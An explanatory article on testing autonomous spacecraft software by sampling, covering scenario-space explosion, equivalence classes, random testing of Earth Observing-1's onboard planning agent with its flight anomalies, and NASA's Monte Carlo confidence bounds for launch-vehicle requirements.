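# Testing spacecraft autonomy by sample when the scenario space is too large to test in full

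## Why a finite scenario space can be too large to test

Spacecraft autonomy is software on board a spacecraft that chooses the vehicle's actions, instead of following a fixed list of commands from Earth. Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, quote NASA's definition of autonomy as a system's ability "to achieve goals while operating independently of external control". Traditionally, a team on the ground reads the telemetry, decides what the spacecraft should do next and transmits a new sequence of commands. A radio signal alone can take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the spacecraft has to make any decision that can't wait for the ground team. The impactor of NASA's Deep Impact mission, for example, had to hit a comet 7 km across at 10 km per second. Nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape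 and orbit from Earth beforehand, so the impactor navigated itself.

Autonomous controllers are harder to test than conventional ones. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) explains that most of the code in a conventional controller consists of sequences that operators start by hand. Testers can rehearse each sequence, and if something odd happens in flight, an expert on the ground picks the response. An autonomous controller must already contain a response to any combination of events that might occur. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Pecheur concluded that a test suite can exercise only a very limited portion of them.

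Engineers therefore test a sample and argue that what held in the sample will probably hold elsewhere. The strength of that argument depends on how they picked the sample and what they assume about the cases they never ran.

### What a test consists of

A *scenario* is one complete test situation: a starting state, some goals or commands, and the events that occur during the run. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) tested the software that let NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1) schedule its own observations. They varied the satellite's starting state and observation goals, and used a simulator to alter conditions during the test.

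A *parameter* is a quantity that varies between scenarios, such as an instrument's mode or the start time of an eclipse. The *scenario space* is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters and their values allow. Test engineers make these choices, so another team could build a different space for the same spacecraft.

A *requirement* is a statement about behaviour that every run must satisfy. For instance, EO-1's Hyperion imager could not stay on for more than 19 minutes without risk of overheating. A *test oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a run met its requirements. A simple oracle for the imager finds every switch-on command in the log and checks that a switch-off follows within 19 minutes.

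Other oracles take work to build. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that a thousand generated inputs are of little help to a tester who does not know what the system should produce for each. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) needed two oracles for the planning program that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. A trivial one checked whether the planner produced a plan within the time limit. The other compared each plan with requirements written in formal logic, after spacecraft experts had reviewed English translations of them. Smith and colleagues admitted that this was not foolproof, since the list could be incomplete or a translation wrong. Even if every scenario in the space were tested, this oracle would miss any defect that breaks no listed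 requirement.

The *operational distribution* is how often each scenario will arise in real use. A scenario space lists the scenarios but not their frequencies. A defect that affects one scenario in a billion can therefore turn up every week if that scenario is part of the normal routine, while a defect that affects half the list may never turn up because those scenarios don't arise in use.

### Counting the scenarios

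When parameters vary independently, every value of one can occur with every value of the others, so the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values. NIST gives the example of an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 platforms. Ten on-off text settings in a word processor make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

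Now take an invented spacecraft, and a fairly modest one.

1. It has 12 components, each in one of 4 modes (say off, standby, on and failed). That gives 4¹², or about 16.8 million, starting states.
2. Its surroundings can be in any of 50 conditions: sunlight or eclipse, antenna in view or not, and so on. The total rises to about 839 million.
3. The run then passes through 5 successive choices among 10 commands. What the software observes along the way can change each choice, so the count has to allow for all 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences.

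The product is about 8.4 × 10¹³ scenarios. At one second each, a single test computer would need some 2.7 million years.

Event timing multiplies the total again. If one sensor can drop out at any of the 60 minutes in a simulated hour, testing every scenario would take about 160 million years instead of 2.7 million.

This multiplication is usually called *state explosion*, and adding hardware does not solve it. A thousand test computers would cut the 2.7 million years to 2,700, but five more components with four modes each would multiply the work by 1,024 and cancel the gain. Sequences are arguably a worse problem for autonomy. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap for missions to unvisited worlds, that as autonomy increases, behaviour comes to depend on sequences of observations and decisions during operations. They judge exhaustive testing of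 such systems infeasible.

### Size alone does not decide it

A large number of scenarios is not by itself a reason to give up on testing them all. Exhaustive testing is feasible when

number of scenarios × time per test ÷ number of testbeds ≤ time available in the schedule,

where a testbed is any computer or rig that can run one test at a time. A program that takes a single 32-bit number as input has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. At a microsecond each, one computer gets through them in about 72 minutes. If each test were instead a three-hour mission simulation, the same 4.3 billion would take about 1.5 million years.

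Some finite input spaces are small enough to test in full. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025) tested 24 functions of the Julia programming language, such as the sine and the exponential, on every single-precision number in each function's domain. For some functions, the domain included all of the roughly 4.28 billion finite numbers in the format. Because they tested every input, they could state the largest error that occurs anywhere in the domain.

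Double-precision numbers take 64 bits, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them are finite. Mikaitis and colleagues spent an hour per function on 168 processor cores and tested between 29 billion and 373 billion inputs for each. For the arctangent, that was about seven of every billion finite inputs. They present their double-precision results as lower bounds on the worst error, because an input they skipped may give a larger one. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026), on a program verifier with its own trigonometric functions, describes the same approach of testing every single-precision number but only a random sample of double-precision ones, in this case 10 billion.

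Spacecraft tests can take hours, which makes it impractical to run every combination. For EO-1, a test took a few hours on average, and just two values per parameter gave over 68 billion combinations. There was also a tradeoff between speed and *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulator or testbed reproduces the real system and its surroundings. EO-1's testers had workstations that ran faster than real time, but these had low fidelity because their processor and operating system differed from the satellite's. The testers also had three high-fidelity testbeds that ran the actual flight software, but only in real time. Each test case covered seven days of operations, so a full case would occupy a testbed for a week. Running continuously, the three testbeds together would finish about 156 cases in a year.

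"Time per test" must also include people's time, which may matter most. Smith and colleagues needed about six work-weeks to run and analyse 289 cases. Running the cases and the automatic checks took roughly half a day. The rest went on updating and debugging the test cases and tools, reviewing output, and filing and closing bug reports, so faster computers would have saved almost no time. Ono and colleagues describe the same limit a quarter of a century later, when simulation campaigns can produce far more output than engineers can realistically review by hand.

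### What the finite list leaves out

The 50 environmental conditions in the example of the invented spacecraft were an assumption. For a real spacecraft, temperature, battery charge, pointing angle and the start time of an eclipse all vary continuously, so testers have to reduce each to a few values before they can count combinations. The finite count therefore understates the real space, often enormously.

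Reducing the scenario space can also remove the cases that matter. For the Deep Space 1 planner, Smith and colleagues used ten plan start times to represent an unlimited range. They chose values for such parameters using a test engineer's intuition about where behaviour might change, or took a high, a middle and a low value. One bug in the planner depended on three continuous quantities: the start-up time of the ion engine, the time remaining until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by luck during integration. A tester who picks values for each quantity separately would find the right combination only by chance, but an equation relating the three would have shown which values to try.

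Test scenarios also rarely specify timing inside the computer. An autonomous controller usually consists of several programs that run side by side, and the order in which the processor executes them can differ from run to run. Pecheur concluded that, because the same inputs can lead to different executions, a successful test does not guarantee correct behaviour even in the scenario that the testers ran. A complete description of a test situation would therefore have to include the scheduling.

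*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) adds the software that connects programs and the actual response of sensors and actuators to the list of factors that affect behaviour. It also criticises the common practice of testing against pre-recorded data. A recording does not respond to the software, so such a test cannot show how a decision changes the situation the software faces next.

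### What makes the space smaller

The safer of two ways to shrink the scenario space is to remove combinations that cannot occur. For example, Deep Space 1's operating rules ensured that a plan from the mission's 12-hour profile would never include goals for ion-engine thrust, so the test generator skipped every case that combined the two. This saves analysis as well as running time, because an impossible set of goals will make a planner fail, and someone then has to work out that the failure doesn't reveal a fault in the planner.

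The more powerful technique is to group scenarios into *equivalence classes*, which Smith and colleagues describe as classes of inputs that produce qualitatively similar behaviour with respect to the requirement under test. If the grouping is right, one test per class is enough. The classes depend on the requirement, so two states that differ only in battery charge may be equivalent for the imager's 19-minute limit but not for a rule about power.

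The invented spacecraft shows how much each technique can save. Suppose its operating rules forbid the same command twice in a row. The number of command sequences falls from 100,000 to 10 × 9⁴ = 65,610, a cut of about a third. Suppose also that, for the requirement in question, all that matters about a component is whether it works, and that the 50 environmental conditions behave as 5 groups. Then 4¹² becomes 2¹² = 4,096, 50 becomes 5, and the total drops from 8.4 × 10¹³ to about 1.3 billion. At a second each on 100 testbeds, that is roughly five months of testing, which some projects could afford. (At three hours per test it would still be 4,600 years.)

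The equivalence classes produced almost all of the saving and almost all of the risk. Leaving out a combination that cannot happen loses nothing, but merging two states assumes that the software treats them alike, which is a risky assumption for planning software. Reinholtz and Patel (2008) explained why in *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration*. Over much of the input space of a planning or scheduling algorithm, a small change of input produces a small change of output, so the responses between two correct ones are probably correct too. But in transition zones, a small change of input produces a radically different plan. Reinholtz and Patel expected failures to concentrate there, partly because faults are common at boundary conditions, and partly because an unusual plan pushes the rest of the spacecraft outside its normal pattern of use. An equivalence class that spans a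 transition zone therefore merges cases that testers should keep separate.

### From the sample to the whole

For most autonomous spacecraft, even the reduced space is too large to test in full. Exhaustive search of a simplified model of the software is sometimes possible, but the results apply only to the model. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) notes that testing a sample can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence, and some bugs do remain after testing. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the Space Shuttle's highly verified avionics software. The onboard planner for the Perseverance Mars rover has about 56,000 lines, so at the Shuttle's rate it would contain five or six defects after all testing.

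The tests also reach too small a share of the space for coverage to justify confidence. A million tests of the invented spacecraft, in its original form, would cover about one scenario in 84 million. Smith and colleagues argued instead that if all the tests pass, and the tests are a representative sample, then there is good reason to expect correct plans for all inputs. The second condition is the harder one to establish. A *representative sample* is a set of tests whose results carry over to the whole space under a stated assumption, and that assumption can rest on three quite different grounds.

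If testers draw scenarios at random from the operational distribution, they can use statistics to put an upper bound on how often the system will fail on that distribution, however large the scenario space is.

A test set can also cover every item on a list, such as all pairs of parameter values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that if every failure involves at most *t* parameters, testing all combinations of *t* parameter values is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing.

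The remaining way to draw conclusions about untested cases is to assume something about the system's structure, for instance that its output changes smoothly between two tested inputs, or that it has no more than a certain number of internal states. If the assumption is true, a well-chosen set of tests can show whether the system behaves correctly in cases that nobody ran.

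## Random sampling for the Earth Observing-1 science agent

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and several partner organisations developed the software agent on the agency's Earth Observing-1 satellite and tested it on randomly drawn scenarios. They drew the test parameters from probability distributions centred on the mission they expected to fly. The agent then ran the satellite for years, and JPL published a dated list of what went wrong, so the tests can be compared with the flight record.

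The project was called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE). NASA had launched the satellite in November 2000, and parts of the new software first ran on it in 2003. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from 7 May 2004. At 13:40 GMT the satellite imaged Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. By 14:47 the onboard software had detected increased heat in the image. By 15:03 it had scheduled a second look in place of a planned image of another volcano, and at 20:10 the satellite imaged Erebus again. The same response would have taken 12 to 26 days with conventional operations.

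NASA had planned a six-month demonstration. According to Chien, it went so well that the software stayed on as the mission's main operations system until 2017.

### Three layers of software

The top layer is a planning program called CASPER. It receives goals, such as images to take and ground stations to contact, and builds a schedule that respects the satellite's limits. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes its method, iterative repair. New goals usually conflict with some constraint. CASPER picks one conflict and a way to fix it, such as moving, adding or removing an activity, then changes the schedule and checks it again, repeating until no conflicts remain. If the planned images would overfill the recorder, CASPER may move one to another time or delete one, and deletion turned out to matter in flight.

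CASPER works on a timescale of tens of minutes. The executive below it, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), expands each scheduled activity into individual commands and reacts within seconds. Before sending a command, SCL checks that the satellite is in the right state for it. Afterwards it checks that the command arrived, and later that the command had the expected effect.

The bottom layer is the satellite's original flight software. It rejects dangerous commands from any source, and if it detects a hazardous state, it puts the satellite into a safe mode until people on the ground can take over.

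Engineers from each subsystem studied the commands that ASE could issue and listed ways they might harm the satellite. Chien reports over 80 hazards. The team put safeguards into every layer where that was feasible. For example, to keep sunlight out of the instruments, CASPER could schedule turns only when the instrument covers were closed, SCL would not run a turning script with a cover open, and the flight software would switch to safe mode if open covers pointed near the Sun.

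The layers were less independent than this suggests. To keep CASPER and SCL consistent, the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model of the satellite. These checks help if the planner breaks its own rules or the satellite departs from the plan, but a mistake in the model ends up in both layers. Cichy and colleagues printed an example that shows how this could happen. According to the comments in the code, calibrating the Hyperion imager requires an open cover, but the model and the check generated from it both require the value "closed". Perhaps only the comment or the label is wrong, but comparing the two layers would not reveal the problem because both require the same value.

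According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the team also left out several checks on time-critical commands. Telemetry reached SCL at varying rates, too slowly to verify everything.

### Counting the possible tests

Cichy and colleagues list 14 parameters that describe the mission, such as the length of an image, and 22 that describe the satellite's state, such as whether an instrument cover is open. Giving each of the 36 parameters just two values, one normal and one failed, produces

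2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736 cases.

At three hours each, one machine would need about 206 billion hours, or 23.5 million years.

Two values only crudely describe a parameter such as the start time of an eclipse. With three values per parameter, there are 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, cases, which would take 51 trillion years to test. The team went on to define five values for each parameter. Testing every combination would require about 1.5 × 10²⁵ cases and 5 × 10²¹ years, and would still not include any events during the run.

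*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2003) set out an earlier test plan for the same satellite, with 16 mission parameters instead of 14. In the version of the list that NASA JPL published, the extra two are when a target comes into view and how long it stays in view. The earlier plan had about 275 billion cases, four times as many as the later one.

The 2003 plan allowed for about 2,400 generated tests, or one for every 115 million of those cases. The team had two months and expected to spend two thirds of the testing time evaluating output and rerunning old tests.

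### Building the sample

The team started from a baseline scenario of normal operations, which they knew from the operators' three years of experience with EO-1. The satellite takes at most five images before sending them down, because the recorder has no room for more. It turns towards the target before each image and back to face the Earth afterwards. After a downlink, it almost always clears the recorder immediately. A sequence of these steps includes every action that the agent would command.

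The first tests ran this scenario with the expected value for every parameter. Any failure was easy to trace because the team had already used the scenario to compare CASPER's command sequences with those the ground team had actually sent. For the remaining tests, the team varied parameters around this baseline, an approach taken from the tests of Deep Space 1's planner.

For each parameter, the team defined a nominal value, an off-nominal range of acceptable values around it, and an extreme range beyond that to represent failures. For example, an eclipse nominally starts 60 minutes into an orbit. A start up to 5 minutes earlier or later is off-nominal, and any other time is extreme.

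The team generated each test by drawing values from normal distributions centred on the nominal values. The standard deviation was half the distance from the nominal value to the edge of the off-nominal range, which was 2.5 minutes for the start of the eclipse. About 95% of draws from a normal distribution fall within two standard deviations of the centre, so about 95% of the simulated eclipses would start within 5 minutes of the expected time, and the other 5% would start outside the acceptable range. The team also altered the distributions to produce off-nominal and extreme test sets, in which some parameters took unusual values more often.

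Because the agent reacts to what happens during a run, the simulator varied the results it reported while an activity was running as well as the starting conditions, using the same distributions for both. This imitated a common experience in flight, where the instruments sometimes recorded for several seconds longer than planned and used more memory than CASPER had predicted. The simulator could also change any parameter at any time, whether or not the agent had just issued a command, to imitate a fault or an outside event.

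The 2003 plan also included a more systematic set of tests. About 150 would vary one parameter at a time, and fewer than 100 would cover all pairs of values. Cichy and colleagues list the baseline tests in place of this set, and NASA JPL's final report still describes the reduced set of pairs only as a plan.

### Testbeds and oracles

An automated harness ran over six years of simulated operations during the first six months of testing. At seven days per case, that is equivalent to about 313 cases, or one for every 220 million combinations in the two-value count. The vast majority of tests ran on the fast but low-fidelity workstations.

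Before clearing a version of the software for flight, the team required a certain amount of running without an identified failure on each kind of platform:

| Platform | Fidelity | Failure-free operation required | Equivalent in seven-day cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | Low: tests the models but not the timing | 1 year | 52 |
| GESPAC single-board computers | Moderate: runs the flight operating system | 1 month | about 4 |
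| EO-1 flight testbeds | High: runs the flight software on the satellite's type of processor | 1 week | 1 |

The team required less test time on platforms that more closely resembled the satellite. Even the 52 cases on workstations are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% per simulated week (the next section explains the calculation).

Good testbeds were scarce because they were expensive. When the project began, EO-1 had only one, with little memory and not very high fidelity. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that ASE paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones. The first took 6 months to arrive, and the last took 12 months to be fully working. Even these were far below what a mainstream mission such as the Mars Exploration Rovers would have.

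The team used two main oracles on the workstations. One was a simulator that checked each activity's timing, state and resource use against the constraints in CASPER's own model. This check can show that the software obeyed the model, but not that the model is correct.

The other was an independent safety monitor. Its developers built it without any knowledge of the CASPER or SCL models, and it read only the commands that the agent issued. For each safety or operating rule, it ran a *state machine*, a small program that tracks the current state and updates it with every command. One of these could check the Hyperion imager's 19-minute limit, for example. The monitor was a much better check on the models, but it wasn't completely independent of them, because its rules came from the same safety and model reviews. Anything the reviewers had misunderstood about the satellite would also have been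 wrong in the monitor.

The flight testbeds used another simulator, VirtualSat. It was developed separately and covered some subsystems that the agent's models left out.

The safety monitor checked only for violations that might endanger the satellite. With little time and money, Cichy and colleagues decided that a missed image would be "unfortunate although tolerable", but that harm to the satellite would not be tolerable. An agent that deleted every image from its schedule could therefore have passed the monitor's checks. Separate software checked whether CASPER had achieved its goals.

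### What went wrong in flight

The team handed over control in stages. In May 2003 they ran only the executive on board, and in July the satellite carried out plans that CASPER had generated on the ground. The satellite took its first autonomous science image in January 2004, and by 14 May the agent had completed all 20 planned demonstrations.

By July 2005, NASA JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, of which four lost images. Many of the others were minor, and they were more frequent after a new release of the software. JPL classed incorrect models of the satellite as the most common cause. For judging the tests, it is more useful to sort the anomalies by what a simulation would have needed in order to reproduce them. Fourteen that JPL describes, from September 2003 to June 2005, fall into four groups:

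| What the anomaly involved | Number | Could the simulated tests have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real hardware or timing | 5 | Not with the simulators as they were |
| Operators or ground procedures | 6 | Mostly not, because the scenarios left them out |
| CASPER's handling of overlapping images | 2 | Yes |
| A bug in the flight software's time code | 1 | Possibly, on a flight testbed |

The most serious hardware anomaly came in November 2003, when the satellite's recorder switched itself off near the end of an image. The shutdown also erased the logs, and the team could not reproduce it on the ground. They agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even if they had not found the cause, but found it after two and a half. The processor had been 80% busy at that point in the recording on the testbed, but in flight it was 100% busy, which kept a routine memory-cleaning task from running.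 If that task had to wait more than 8 seconds, the flight software treated the delay as a fault and shut the recorder down, even though the delay was harmless. Chien and colleagues discovered this response only by reading the code, since the available documentation did not mention it.

Another anomaly, in July 2004, stopped an ordinary downlink. SCL would not switch on the radio transceiver until its voltage and current readings were at the right level, but those readings are valid only once the transceiver is on. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, explains that the testbed had no transceiver and its simulator always reported the "on" values. Operators noticed the warnings and started the downlink by hand. SCL had not cleared the recorder, because the downlink had not finished, so the images survived.

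This scenario was ordinary, since the baseline includes a downlink. With realistic voltages, the simulation would probably have failed on its first run. With the team's simulator, no number of random draws would have exposed the mistake.

In early 2005, a new program for summarising images wrote its results over memory that CASPER was using, and the processor reset itself some time later, while the satellite was apparently idle. The testbeds had no recorder to supply valid image data, so ground tests had missed the error. The team found it by reviewing what had changed in the latest release.

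#### People on the ground

In April 2004 an operator sent a routine command to clear some counters, and the recorder's processor reset. A buffer in the original software had overflowed because ASE had been issuing far more commands than the buffer's designers had allowed for. Nobody had tested the system on the ground with the mix of agent and operator commands that was normal in flight. A year later, a new ground procedure deleted a file of goals while CASPER was still reading it, and the planner stopped working.

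The tests could, in principle, have produced one of the operator anomalies. In January 2005, operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched its transceiver on by hand. CASPER's model allowed a transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off. The next planned contact would have turned on a transceiver that was already on, so CASPER deleted the contact. By the time the operators switched the transceiver off, it was too late to restore the contact safely. The simulator could have imitated this by changing the transceiver's state a few hours before a contact. Deleting a contact broke no safety rule, however, so the safety monitor would have passed the run, and only the check on CASPER's goals might have caught the problem.

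#### Overlapping images

A random sample of scenarios ought to find anomalies like two that occurred on Earth Observing-1. One occurred in February 2005, when CASPER tried to resolve a conflict between two overlapping images and left the satellite in an abnormal state. Every later image conflicted with that state, so CASPER deleted each one. The mission lost eleven images before operators noticed that none were arriving.

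In June, a similar conflict left a command to open the instrument covers in the schedule without the matching command to close them. The satellite was next due to turn back towards the Earth with the covers still open, which was the hazard that the safety review had identified. SCL's script detected the open covers, so a lower layer caught the planner's unsafe plan, as the designers had intended.

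The sample may have missed these cases because the baseline had one science goal per orbit, which left little opportunity for overlaps. Another possible reason is that the versions flying in 2005 never went through the broad simulation campaign. Chien and colleagues found that for later releases such testing took months "for little payoff", so they focused their tests on whatever had changed. That was a reasonable use of limited time, but it means the six simulated years are evidence mainly about early versions of the software.

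### The cost of centring the sample on the expected mission

The team had good reason to sample around a baseline. If it had drawn tests evenly from the 2³⁶ cases instead, each parameter would have been in its failed state half the time, and an average test would have contained 18 simultaneous failures. Only about one test in 9 million would have had three or fewer. With so many failures, the planner could have done almost nothing useful in a typical test, and the team would have learned very little about ordinary operations.

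The drawback is that combinations of unusual values become rare. If the draws are independent, two particular parameters both take extreme values in about one nominal test in 480, and three do so in about one in 10,600. A fault that appears only when two particular parameters are both extreme therefore has slightly less than an even chance of appearing in 313 such tests, and a fault that requires three has about a 3% chance.

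The off-nominal and extreme sets improve those odds, but they make the results harder to interpret. If testers draw late eclipses ten times as often as they occur, the share of tests that pass no longer estimates how often the system will succeed in service. Testers can correct for this by giving each late-eclipse result a tenth of the weight, if they know the true frequencies.

It is not clear that the EO-1 test cases followed the distribution of conditions in flight. The curves were based on ranges that engineers considered acceptable and a rule for the standard deviation, not on how often each value had occurred. Real disturbances also tend to occur together. For example, if the satellite missed a ground contact just before the test period, its recorder should start fuller. A generator that draws each parameter separately will produce that combination only by coincidence. So even the nominal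 set was an informed guess at the operational distribution, and the results do not give a precise probability of failure in flight.

The mission also changed. The sample described a short experiment, but the software went on to operate the satellite full time. NASA JPL acknowledges that the software had not gone through the full suite of tests typical for such software, because nobody had intended it for continuous operations.

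Still, a wider sample would probably have prevented few of the anomalies. Eleven of the fourteen involved hardware, timing or people, and in most of those cases the simulation did not include the cause. Chien similarly concluded that most of ASE's anomalies were systems-engineering issues that showed up in the software, rather than core programming errors. More faithful simulators and tests with real operators would have been a better use of effort than more random draws.

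EO-1 had already finished its main mission, so the team could risk discovering some of these problems in orbit. Chien and colleagues point out that they could not have accepted as much risk on a newly launched spacecraft.

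## Launch-vehicle simulations and what a sample without failures proves

NASA's rocket engineers also test with randomly drawn scenarios. Unlike the Earth Observing-1 team, they decide in advance how often the rocket may miss a requirement and what risk of being wrong about that rate they will accept. Those two numbers determine how many simulations they have to run.

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer simulates thousands of rocket flights, each with uncertain quantities, such as winds or engine performance, drawn at random from assumed distributions. Hanson and Hall's *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation* (2008) described how NASA was using the technique to design Ares I, the rocket meant to carry the Orion spacecraft. In August 2010, Hanson and Beard's *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification* explained the statistics to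 a conference of guidance and control engineers. NASA published their longer technical paper, *Applying Monte Carlo simulation to launch vehicle design and requirements analysis*, in September 2010.

A typical NASA requirement specifies how to verify it. The simulation must show that the rocket meets the requirement in at least a certain percentage of cases, with 10% *consumer risk*, which is the chance of accepting a design that falls short. Hanson and Beard use 99.73% and 99.865%, which correspond to "three sigma" for a normal distribution, counting both tails or only one, respectively. The rocket may therefore miss the requirement in up to 0.27% or 0.135% of cases.

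### Deriving the bound

The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a scenario drawn from a stated distribution violates a requirement. If p is 1%, a single run passes with probability 0.99, and n independent runs all pass with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 runs and just under 5% for 299.

Suppose 299 runs have all passed. A system that fails 1% of the time would do that well less than one time in twenty, and a worse system would do so even less often. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore reject every failure probability of 1% or more. In general, if α is the accepted risk, n passes in a row rule out every p for which

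(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the number of runs needed:

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this comes to 299 runs for a failure probability of 1% and 2,995 runs for 0.1%. The lowest p that the runs rule out is the *confidence bound*. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, and lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

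Hanson and Beard calculate that with NASA's 10% risk, 852 runs without a failure are enough for the 0.27% limit and 1,705 for the 0.135% limit. A stricter 5% risk would require 1,109 and 2,218 runs.

The 10% is the chance that a bad design passes. The chance that a design that has passed is bad is different, because it also depends on how many bad designs are tested. Suppose 10 of 100 designs never fail and the other 90 fail slightly more than 0.27% of the time. After 852 runs of each, all 10 good designs have passed, but so have about 9 of the bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted designs don't meet the requirement.

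### When some runs fail

A failed run doesn't have to sink the design. If k runs fail, the tester asks how likely a system would be to produce k failures or fewer, and rejects every p for which

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. When k is zero, only the (1 − p)ⁿ of the earlier formula remains. Each failure increases the sample needed, by between 155 and 1,175 runs in these examples:

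| Failures among the runs | Runs needed for p below 1%, at 5% risk | For p below 0.27%, at 10% risk | For p below 0.135%, at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 852 | 1,705 |
| 1 | 473 | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,970 | 3,941 |

If the tester stops at 299 runs anyway, one failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

Hanson and Beard warn against estimating the failure probability by dividing failures by runs. If 5 runs in 2,000 fail, that division gives 0.25%, but a system with a true failure probability of 0.463% would still produce five or fewer failures in one of every ten batches of 2,000 runs. NASA accepts that 10% risk, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.463%.

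Tests with small samples also reject good designs. A rocket with a true failure rate of 0.20% meets the 0.27% limit, but it will fail a test of 2,000 runs with at most two failures allowed about 75% of the time. With 20,000 runs and 44 failures allowed, the chance of rejection drops to about 25%, and with 200,000 runs it is practically zero. Engineers who can run only the small sample have to make the rocket better than the requirement, which can mean carrying less payload.

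Repeating a failed simulation test with new random numbers raises the chance that an unchanged design will eventually pass. A design with a failure probability of exactly 0.27% has a 10% chance of completing an 852-run test without failure, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of seven such tests. Repairing the software and testing again is legitimate, but the count of successful runs has to restart because the earlier runs tested a different program.

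The more requirements engineers check, the more they are likely to accept wrongly, and the Ares I simulations had hundreds of outputs of interest. If engineers check 100 requirements, each with a 10% risk of wrong acceptance, they might wrongly accept up to 10 on average. One remedy is to count a run as failed if it violates any requirement, so that a single bound covers all of them.

The same arithmetic can set a design value, such as the acceleration that the structure has to withstand. There is a 10% chance that all of 1,705 simulated flights stay below the 99.865th percentile of acceleration. So with 90% confidence, the highest acceleration among them is at or above that percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. But this method uses almost none of the data. For a one-in-a-million failure and only 2,000 runs, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating,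 which adds considerable uncertainty.

### Which rocket the runs represent

All of this depends on the distribution the computer draws from. Hanson and Beard separate what engineers will know by launch day from what remains unknown until the rocket is in the air. Before a flight, engineers weigh the components, fire the upper-stage engine on a test stand and estimate the burn rate of the solid first stage from a small motor test. On launch day, they also measure the wind.

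When one large simulation draws everything at random, the overall failure rate can obscure a high risk for some rockets. Suppose 5% of the assembled rockets are heavy and slow, and that these fail 2% of the time while the others never fail. The overall failure probability is 0.1%, which satisfies even the stricter limit. But a slow rocket still has a 1 in 50 chance of failure, and the engineers would have known before launch that it was slow.

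For Ares I, NASA therefore defined several difficult vehicles and ran a separate simulation for each. The slow, heavy one had to deliver its payload in the coldest month. The light, fast one had to survive the loads and heating of a summer launch, when the solid motor burns fastest. Only the uncertainties that would remain on launch day varied at random. (Flight control was an exception. There, the engineers left some fixed but unknown properties in the random draws, such as the way the rocket vibrates, and Hanson and Beard advise testing these one at a time as well.)

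Even then, more runs help only if the models are right, because "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics". The US government cancelled Ares I before a complete rocket had flown, so there is no operational record to compare with the predictions.

### Why the size of the space drops out

None of these calculations used the number of possible scenarios, because each random draw fails with probability p whether 10 scenarios in a thousand fail or 687 million in 68 billion.

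The size of the scenario space does matter when the sample is a large part of it. If there are only 1,000 scenarios and the tester never draws the same one twice, each pass leaves fewer scenarios that could fail, and 258 passing runs are enough for a 1% bound. A million scenarios require 299 runs, as do the 8.4 × 10¹³ scenarios of the invented spacecraft and even an infinite space.

This makes random sampling powerful, but a sample without failures only puts a bound on the failure rate. The two-value count for Earth Observing-1 was 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, cases. If 299 uniform draws all passed, the 1% bound on the failure rate would still allow about 687 million failing cases.

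The bound also doesn't locate those cases, which might all share one cause. In uniform sampling, a given combination of values for seven two-valued parameters occurs in an average of 1 in 128 draws, or 0.78% of the time. A fault that this combination always triggers has about a 10% chance of escaping all 299 tests, and it would appear in service whenever the combination occurred.

If the tester draws from the operational distribution instead, the bound applies to how often failures occur in use, which is usually more relevant. But nearly every scenario on the list could still fail, as long as the failing ones together arise less than 1% of the time.

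### One failure-free year for Earth Observing-1

The Earth Observing-1 team required one simulated year without failures on workstations, equivalent to about 52 week-long cases. If the cases were independent and matched flight conditions, meeting this requirement would give a 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure of 1 − 0.05^(1/52), or about 5.6% per week.

An upper bound of 5.6% on the weekly failure rate is weak for a satellite that operates all year. The bound is defined as the rate at which a system has only a 5% chance of getting through 52 weeks without failure, so a system at the bound would have a 95% chance of failing during its next year.

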